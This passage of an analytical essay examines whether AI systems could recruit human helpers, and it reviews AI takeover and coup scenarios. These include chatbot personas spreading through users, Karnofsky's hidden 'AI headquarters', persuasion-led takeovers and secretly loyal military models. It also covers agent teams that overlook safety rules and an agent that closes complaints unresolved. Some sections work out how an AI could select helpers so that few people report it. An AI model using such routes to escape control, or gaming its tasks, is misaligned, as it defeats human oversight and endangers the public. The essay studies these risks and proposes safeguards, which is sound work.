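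*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, which Adele Lopez published on LessWrong in September 2025, collected accounts, many from Reddit, of users whose chatbot, most often GPT-4o, had taken on a mystical persona that often invoked spirals. The users posted the persona's manifestos, argued for AI rights, and shared prompts meant to bring out the same persona in other people's chatbots. Some also posted coded messages for other AI systems to read. Lopez compared the persona to a parasite because it spread through its users, sometimes at their expense, but she did not claim that it must have planned to.

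Nobody knows how common this is. Lopez went looking for such accounts, and people who fill forums with manifestos are easy to find. One enthusiast with several accounts can look like a movement, and some of the users may have been playing a game or writing fiction. The posts also don't show how much of the persona came from the model and how much from what the user had typed. Copying a text into a forum is easy, so people's willingness to do it is weak evidence that they would do something harder, such as renting a van.

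### Devotion and its drawbacks

A person persuaded by a chatbot does not need to be paid, so the police have no payment to trace. The person may also keep going after a paid recruit would have given up. They know they are acting for an AI system, and someone in love with a chatbot is unlikely to share the usual reluctance to take orders from one.

But devoted people do not necessarily have skill or good judgement. Chail had a homemade mask and, in his own words, no combat experience. Deluded people also tend to worry those around them. Gavalas suddenly left the company he had helped to build, and his father noticed that something was wrong, though too late. Someone who must borrow a key from a landlord or pass as an ordinary contractor needs to avoid that kind of attention.

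The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI would need only modest persuasive ability to gain power through human helpers. A commenter imagined a likeable model with a following of young engineers and security experts, but conceded that this group seemed surprisingly resistant. Most of the people the commenter had seen declare their love for GPT-4o or Claude were older, and about four fifths were women. This is one person's impression, but if it is roughly right, the people most attached to chatbots are not the ones with access to the computers an AI system would want.

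Persuaded people are also hard to direct. They have their own idea of what the chatbot wants, and the chatbot may be wrong about what they are doing. The GPT-4o campaigners chose their own cause and methods. A principal can dock a worker's pay for ignoring an instruction, but a chatbot has to persuade a believer again if they misunderstand.

The conversations also leave a written record. Chail's messages ended up in court, and Gavalas's father found his son's on a computer. The company that runs the chatbot has a copy too, but it may not act on it. In June 2025 OpenAI identified Jesse Van Rootselaar's account for "furtherance of violent activities" and considered telling the police. OpenAI banned the account, but O'Brien reports that she got round the ban with a second one. She killed eight people in British Columbia the following February, and the province sued OpenAI in September 2026.

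### One in a million

With enough users, even very rare behaviour involves many people. In October 2025, ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15 percent of them showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it and 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, perhaps with some overlap. The company warned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure. Being attached to a chatbot is also very different from obeying it.

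The table below is an illustration. Its rates are invented, apart from the second row, which is of the same order as OpenAI's estimate.

| Group | Assumed rate | People |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users of a chatbot | | 1,000,000,000 |
| Strongly attached to it | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Would run a risky errand for it | 1 in 1,000 of those | 1,000 |
| Could do it competently and discreetly | 1 in 10 of those | 100 |

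If only one user in a million would run an errand for an AI system, a system with a billion users would still have a thousand helpers. If it wanted only disruption, as Russia's handlers often do, it could use them wherever they lived. Even a hundred competent helpers would be much less useful for a job in one particular building. If one user in 200 lives near the building, the chance that at least one of the hundred does is about 39 percent, and that person may not have the trade the job requires, such as electrical work.

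The system would also have to find them. If it asked all one million attached users, 999,000 would refuse, and if one in 10,000 of those reported the request, there would be about a hundred complaints, as many as there were competent helpers. If it could instead use past conversations to pick the 10,000 likeliest users, and all thousand willing people were among them, only 9,000 would refuse and it could expect about one complaint. Months of intimate conversation might make that selection possible, and no recruiter on Telegram has anything comparable. The company running the chatbot could search the same conversations for an odd request that appeared in thousands of accounts, if the model was still running on computers the company controlled.

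## Takeover and coup scenarios that depend on human helpers

Some writers on AI risk think that recruiting people could be a step towards a takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over a society, though an AI system with a thousand helpers would still be far from able to run a country. Others worry that human rulers will replace their soldiers and officials with AI systems, removing the people who might have refused an order. Both could happen, since an AI system or a ruler might need people at first and discard them later.

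### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky set out the best-known version of the takeover argument in his 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He argued that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if they tried. He assumed that they would try and that they would cooperate with each other.

The argument starts with numbers. Training an AI model takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level system would take 10³⁰ operations, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computers that trained the system could then run it for

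10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

That is enough for about 300 million copies to work for a year, more than a hundred times the personnel of the American armed forces. The copies could earn money and pay for more copies.

People could still switch the computers off, so the AI systems would need property they controlled, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". They might get it by deceiving or threatening people, or by promising to treat them well later. The authorities might not notice the headquarters because it would officially belong to humans. From there, the AI systems could build resources until they could overpower everyone else. Karnofsky calls the details speculative. He compares the AI systems to a vast population of skilled people on another planet who attack civilization using only the internet.

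| Premise | What supports it | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems could be very numerous | Software is easy to copy | Other people own the computers |
| They would cooperate | Copies of one model are much alike | Teams of copies can drop a shared goal |
| They could earn money | Software already does paid work | Andon Market lost money |
| They could find helpers | RentAHuman's sign-ups, Russia's recruits | Many recruits are careless |
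| Helpers would keep quiet | Most Manhattan Project workers knew nothing | They trusted their employer, and Los Alamos had spies |
| The base would survive discovery | Russia's officers have survived exposure | They have a state to protect them |

Finding helpers looks like the easiest step, and much easier than keeping them. If a helper officially owns the headquarters, he can sell it, lock the door or demand more money, and the AI system cannot take him to court. It could threaten him, but he could then go to the police.

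The premise that the base would survive discovery seems the weakest. Karnofsky expects governments to hesitate to attack an established headquarters, as they hesitate to attack small countries. But small countries have armies, and the AI systems would first have to get through a period in which a few police officers could end the plan. He also expects some warning signs, but points out that civil wars have them too and still break out quickly. Other AI systems might help people spot the danger. Karnofsky replies that this would not help if those systems were also willing to side against humans, which is a further assumption.

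### Arguments from persuasion

A sufficiently persuasive AI system might need no robots or weapons of its own, because people would do the fighting, the managing and even the research for it. To an outsider, the takeover would look like one group of people conquering another.

Persuasion could also cause a takeover of sorts without any AI system having a plan. People might use a persuasion tool to strengthen their own belief in an ideology, then use the same tool to recruit others. Their faction could end up devoted to goals that few of its members would have chosen at the start. Even a shift in opinion of a few percentage points might matter across a whole society if people acted on it.

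*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* cites Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon as counterexamples to the idea that there is "mostly an efficient market for power". A friend of its author held this view, which implies that anyone who finds a new way to gain power soon meets rivals who notice and push back. The essay argues that an AI system could back several ambitious people at once and drop those who made no progress. Lenin failed for years before a war gave him his chance, and an AI system could wait too. The essay suggests that the heads of AI companies would be the most obvious people to persuade, since their products already reach so many others.

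However, these examples include only people who succeeded. Many people have wanted power as badly as Lenin did, and most of them failed. An AI system would improve its odds by backing ten candidates, but this could leave nine disappointed politicians who knew what it had offered them.

An AI system that helped a candidate take over a country might not be able to control him afterward. The conservative politicians who helped make Hitler chancellor in January 1933 expected to control him, but he soon pushed them aside. Once in power, the candidate would command an army and would no longer need the AI system's advice. He might keep the system because it was useful, but he could also have it switched off.

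A commenter on the essay asked what a persuasive AI system would do with power while it still needed people to run everything. Another answered that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the deployment of robots, and then take over. That plan is consistent, but the AI system would depend on human goodwill until the robots were built.

### What the critics say

Critics of these scenarios object that they assume any clever system could lead people. Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler inspired great numbers of people through their presence, their speeches and a record of success, and a system that communicates by text or video may not inspire the same loyalty. It could use a charismatic front man, but then it would depend on him. Most successful leaders did not win their following through bribes or threats, and governments can freeze the money for bribes. If the system acquired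 territory, other countries could blockade it. Even Vladimir Putin, who has a state and an army, has great difficulty imposing his will on a neighbour.

The critics also ask where an AI system would learn to manage people, since many brilliant people never learn to. Defenders answer that models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and from conversations with millions of users. Luna, the manager of Andon Market, had that kind of training but could not enforce its own lateness policy, though later models may well do better. Defenders also point to advisers who ruled through a monarch. Some kept control for years, while others lost it when the monarch stopped listening.

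Physical projects also take time. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from initial design to production at scale, and an American aircraft carrier took about ten years to build and fit out. Defenders of these scenarios reply that a much better planner would need fewer tests and make fewer mistakes. That could shorten the work considerably, but every extra month gives the people involved another chance to quit, ask questions or talk.

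The point about charisma leaves out that people also obey orders because of the office that issues them. Dutch town clerks registered Jews during the German occupation even though they weren't devoted to the Germans. But an AI system would first have to gain control of such an office.

Another criticism is that a protected base would be more plausible if it weren't secret. If the United States and China regarded advanced AI as decisive, each might build fortified sites for it, with their own power supply and guards. The staff could be isolated and fiercely nationalistic. Humans would then have knowingly given the AI systems a headquarters, without being manipulated. The Manhattan Project built places much like this in under three years. But the guards and whoever controlled the electricity would work for the government, so the AI systems would still have to turn the site against its owners.

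Another part of the same criticism is that 300 million new workers might not be very useful. A manager who suddenly received a million staff would have to invent jobs and a hierarchy for them, and new products would still need trials and regulatory approval. Karnofsky's argument probably holds with far fewer copies, since a few million would be plenty to write messages and plan.

### Coups without soldiers who can refuse

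Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) begins with the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, officials to run the ministries, and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people might refuse. AI systems loyal to one person, such as a head of state, a general or the chief executive of an AI company, could replace them. The scenario requires AI systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as military planning, and some versions also require robots that can fully replace soldiers.

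Military AI systems might be openly loyal to a leader. Forethought imagines a system whose makers train it to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when they conflict. The loyalty might also be secret, if a company's leaders had their AI systems build it into later models that the army then bought. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves. A plotter would not need the whole army to be automated, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when nobody else intervened.

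The German occupations support the premise that refusal matters, but they also show that ordinary people's consciences were a weak check on violence against a minority. The Hungarian gendarmes stopped filling trains when Horthy told them to, whereas machines that obeyed Eichmann would have continued. But the gendarmes had already obeyed for eight weeks, and at Józefów few of the policemen accepted the offer to be excused from the shooting.

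Human helpers may be a stronger check on a coup. Soldiers in a coup have to act against their own institutions without knowing who will win, and each soldier's choice depends on what he expects the others to do. Forethought notes that mature democracies rarely experience military coups because soldiers are loyal to their institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An officer who could give his orders to software would not have to overcome that expectation.

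Software could also refuse more reliably than people. A plotter can replace a person who refuses, but if one copy of a model refuses an order, the other copies are likely to refuse it too. However, the same uniformity helps a plotter who can alter the model, and the older models that Köbis and colleagues tested obeyed dishonest orders much more often than people did.

### Losing influence without a coup

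*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that needs security forces cannot do too much harm to the population it recruits them from, and the forces can refuse particular orders, as individuals or as whole organizations. Officials and judges likewise use their own judgement when they apply the law.

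AI would make governments less dependent on human helpers even if every system worked as intended. States would adopt it to keep up with rivals, save money, and avoid factions and bribery among their staff. Citizens might get better services and less crime but lose the means to resist a government that turned against them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such states to oil-rich ones, which depend less on taxing their people and tend to listen to them less. The comparison supports at most a tendency, since Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

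Human discretion also has a worse record than the argument suggests. Boston's housing clerks used theirs to defeat racial integration, and a ruler who removed discretion from such an office might treat people more fairly. But officials would also lose the ability to obstruct policy, which people have used for good and bad ends. A society may miss that ability only when it gets a bad ruler.

### The emperor's red brush

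A ruler can also keep his officials and still lose control to whoever drafts his decisions. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) draws this lesson from imperial China. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister so that he alone would decide. He and his successors could not read everything the provinces sent, so secretaries in the Cabinet began to attach a slip with a proposed answer to each document. The emperor could approve the slip in red ink or write his own reply, but to reject it he had to work out the matter again from the beginning. According to an official history, the result was that "whatever the Cabinet proposes, the Emperor approves".

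Other dynasties lost control at different points. Under the Tang, palace eunuchs who began as messengers came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. At the Qin court, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse, then punished the officials who said it was a deer, and after that nobody dared to correct him. Niu sees similar risks in AI systems that draft replies, choose which documents to retrieve, or learn to tell users what they want to hear.

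An AI system that drafted what a minister signs could direct a whole ministry. The minister could lose control even if the system had no aim of its own, because a careless draft becomes policy as easily as one written to manipulate.

The Ming secretaries were less secure than they appear in the story. Zhang Juzheng dominated the government for a decade as senior grand secretary, but after his death in 1582 the emperor confiscated his family's property. Secretaries also had rivals eager to report their mistakes. If a minister instead relies on one copy of an AI model to check another, both copies may make the same mistake.

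Niu also compared countries between 2016 and 2024, and found that those with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after accounting for the growth of their AI industries. These governments may hide their failures or may have fewer of them, and the data cannot show which. The history therefore supports the argument better than the statistics do.

### Would AI-run organizations lose less control?

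By Williamson's arithmetic, a long chain of people causes a large loss of control. The technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) that a company staffed entirely by AI systems would avoid most of this loss. In his example, Google could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of its chief executive, which would share the same goals, pool everything they learned and communicate almost perfectly. Patel said he was only 25 percent sure that this roughly described how such firms would work.

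He also expected the problem to get worse at the top, between AI managers who knew everything and shareholders who knew almost nothing. If each of five internal links preserved 99 percent of the intention, the firm would preserve about 95 percent of it overall, compared with 59 percent for the human chain, where each link preserves 90 percent. But if the AI managers carried out only 60 percent of what the shareholders wanted, the total would fall to 57 percent, slightly worse than the human chain. An AI system acting for itself has no shareholders, so it would keep the full 95 percent.

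Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, agree that human traits, such as slow communication and a dislike of work, seem to set the usual limits on firm size. But they doubt that designers can be sure what their AI agents are trying to achieve. They also warn that copies of an agent make the same mistakes at the same time, so their errors do not cancel out.

An agent can miss part of an order even when it wants the same thing as its principal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that is told to resolve customer complaints quickly and closes them unresolved. Bonuses cannot fix this, so the remaining options are to check the agent's work and limit what it can do. Copies of an AI can also want different things if their instructions differ. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the example of two copies of Claude, one told to book a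 flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. It is hard to say whether they would cooperate or fight over the booking.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of copies on 12 business and software tasks. The teams did better at the business goals but worse at following ethical rules. Team members concentrated on their own part of the job and overlooked constraints on the whole.

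Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). In one task, AI agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager divided it among eight programmers, all copies of the same model.

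With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the sepsis detection rate of the team's program was about 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and about one point with the weaker Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so the gap does not consistently grow or shrink as models become more capable.

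Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Team members were less likely to test the finished program, and when they noticed harm, they often ignored it or treated it as someone else's job. Reviewing each other's work did not reliably help. Putting one agent in charge of safety and having the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone brought the results back to the single agent's level.

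These teams lost much of an instruction when one member passed it to another, even though every member was the same model. But unlike the members of Patel's imaginary firm, they did not share memory. The remedy also took little effort, and a principal with bad aims could use it to keep its goals from getting lost.

The result is more worrying for anyone who hopes that AI systems will refuse bad orders. Dividing the work made the models less likely to refuse, much as dividing a crime into errands produces innocent agents. A model that would reject a whole plan might help with one piece of it if it couldn't see the rest.

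According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), some controls from human organizations still work on AI agents, such as keeping records and never letting the same agent both propose and approve a decision. Threats of dismissal or a lawsuit do not work on AI agents, and a complaints procedure that moves at human speed is too slow, since a failure can spread before anyone reads the complaint.

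For some time, most such organizations would still include people. In *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history, companies automate their managers first, while human directors stay at the top and human workers do the physical jobs until cheap robots arrive. Andon Market is already organized in roughly this way.

### Opening a bakery

Suppose a bakery chain uses an AI system to open a branch in a new town, and wants to hide its name from a local rival until opening day. The job involves twelve people. In the table, "the client" means the chain.

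| People | What they must know | Could software replace them? |
|---|---|---|
| Property agent, lawyer, bookkeeper, buyer, recruiter, project manager | The client and the plan | Largely |
| Director who signs the lease | The client and the plan | No |
| Landlord, building inspector | That it will be a bakery | No |
| Electrician, oven fitter, baker | That it will be a bakery | Not yet |

If each person has a 5 percent chance of refusing the job, a figure used only for illustration, the chance that at least one refuses is 46 percent with twelve people and 26 percent with six. Most refusals would require only a phone call to find someone else. But a refusal by the landlord or the inspector could stop the project, and software can't replace either of them.

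The software helps more with keeping the secret. Suppose anyone who knows who the client is has a 5 percent chance of revealing the secret, and anyone who knows only about the bakery has a 1 percent chance of guessing it and telling someone. With twelve people, the chance of a leak is about 34 percent. With software in the six office jobs, it is about 10 percent. Halving the number of people cuts the risk by more than two thirds because the office jobs require knowing who the client is. The software also adds a risk, since its supplier may keep records of every conversation.

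Nobody has a reason to object to helping run a bakery. But if half of all people would refuse to serve a purpose, seven people who knew about it would all agree less than 1 percent of the time, while one person would agree half the time. A careful principal would choose people who were more likely to agree, but needing fewer of them, as an automated office does, would still matter much more for a bad purpose than for a harmless one. Automating the office would not replace the electrician, who might notice that the building was not a bakery.

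### Keeping the power to refuse

One proposal is to keep people in key posts, such as those that release weapons or authorize arrests. The Ming emperors show that a person with the right to refuse may still approve everything. Niu gives a modern example from the Netherlands, where tax officials could in theory review the file of any family that an algorithm had marked as a fraud risk, but in practice could rarely overcome the presumption of guilt. For such a post to be useful, its holder would need time, access to the original evidence and a rule that nothing happens until they agree. Niu calls such delays "auditable friction" and would also record which documents a system had left out.

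A country that requires human approval for each military action may lose to one that does not, and officials will feel that pressure in a crisis. It would make sense to require humans only for decisions that are rare and hard to reverse. The clearest case is using force against a country's own citizens, since a foreign rival gains little if that decision takes an extra hour.

Forethought wants AI systems themselves to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. Developers would write this into the rules for their models, and outside groups would test the models and search them for secret loyalties. Armies would buy from several suppliers so that one corrupted model could not control everything. No single person would direct enough military AI to seize power.

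It is hardest to tell which orders are lawful in a constitutional crisis, when the decision matters most, because two authorities may each claim to be the legal government and a plotter could use AI to write convincing justifications. A system that can overrule a president also has to rely on its own judgement, which is what worries Karnofsky's readers about AI takeover. That danger would be smaller if such systems could only stop work and report the order, and never act against the person who gave it. A plotter would then need people or other machines to do the job, and a system with mistaken judgement could do no more than halt.

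The experiments with teams suggest that splitting a plan into pieces could defeat this safeguard. One AI agent, or preferably a person, would need to see the whole plan and have the authority to stop it.

Whistleblower protection matters because insiders are often the only people who know about wrongdoing, as in many of the Soviet frauds. A California law passed in 2025 protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. Laws like this would help less as AI systems took over the research, because fewer people would be in a position to report. Governments could require that a minimum number of people who don't share a boss have full access to the most capable systems. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but dismissing all of those people at once would be a warning sign.
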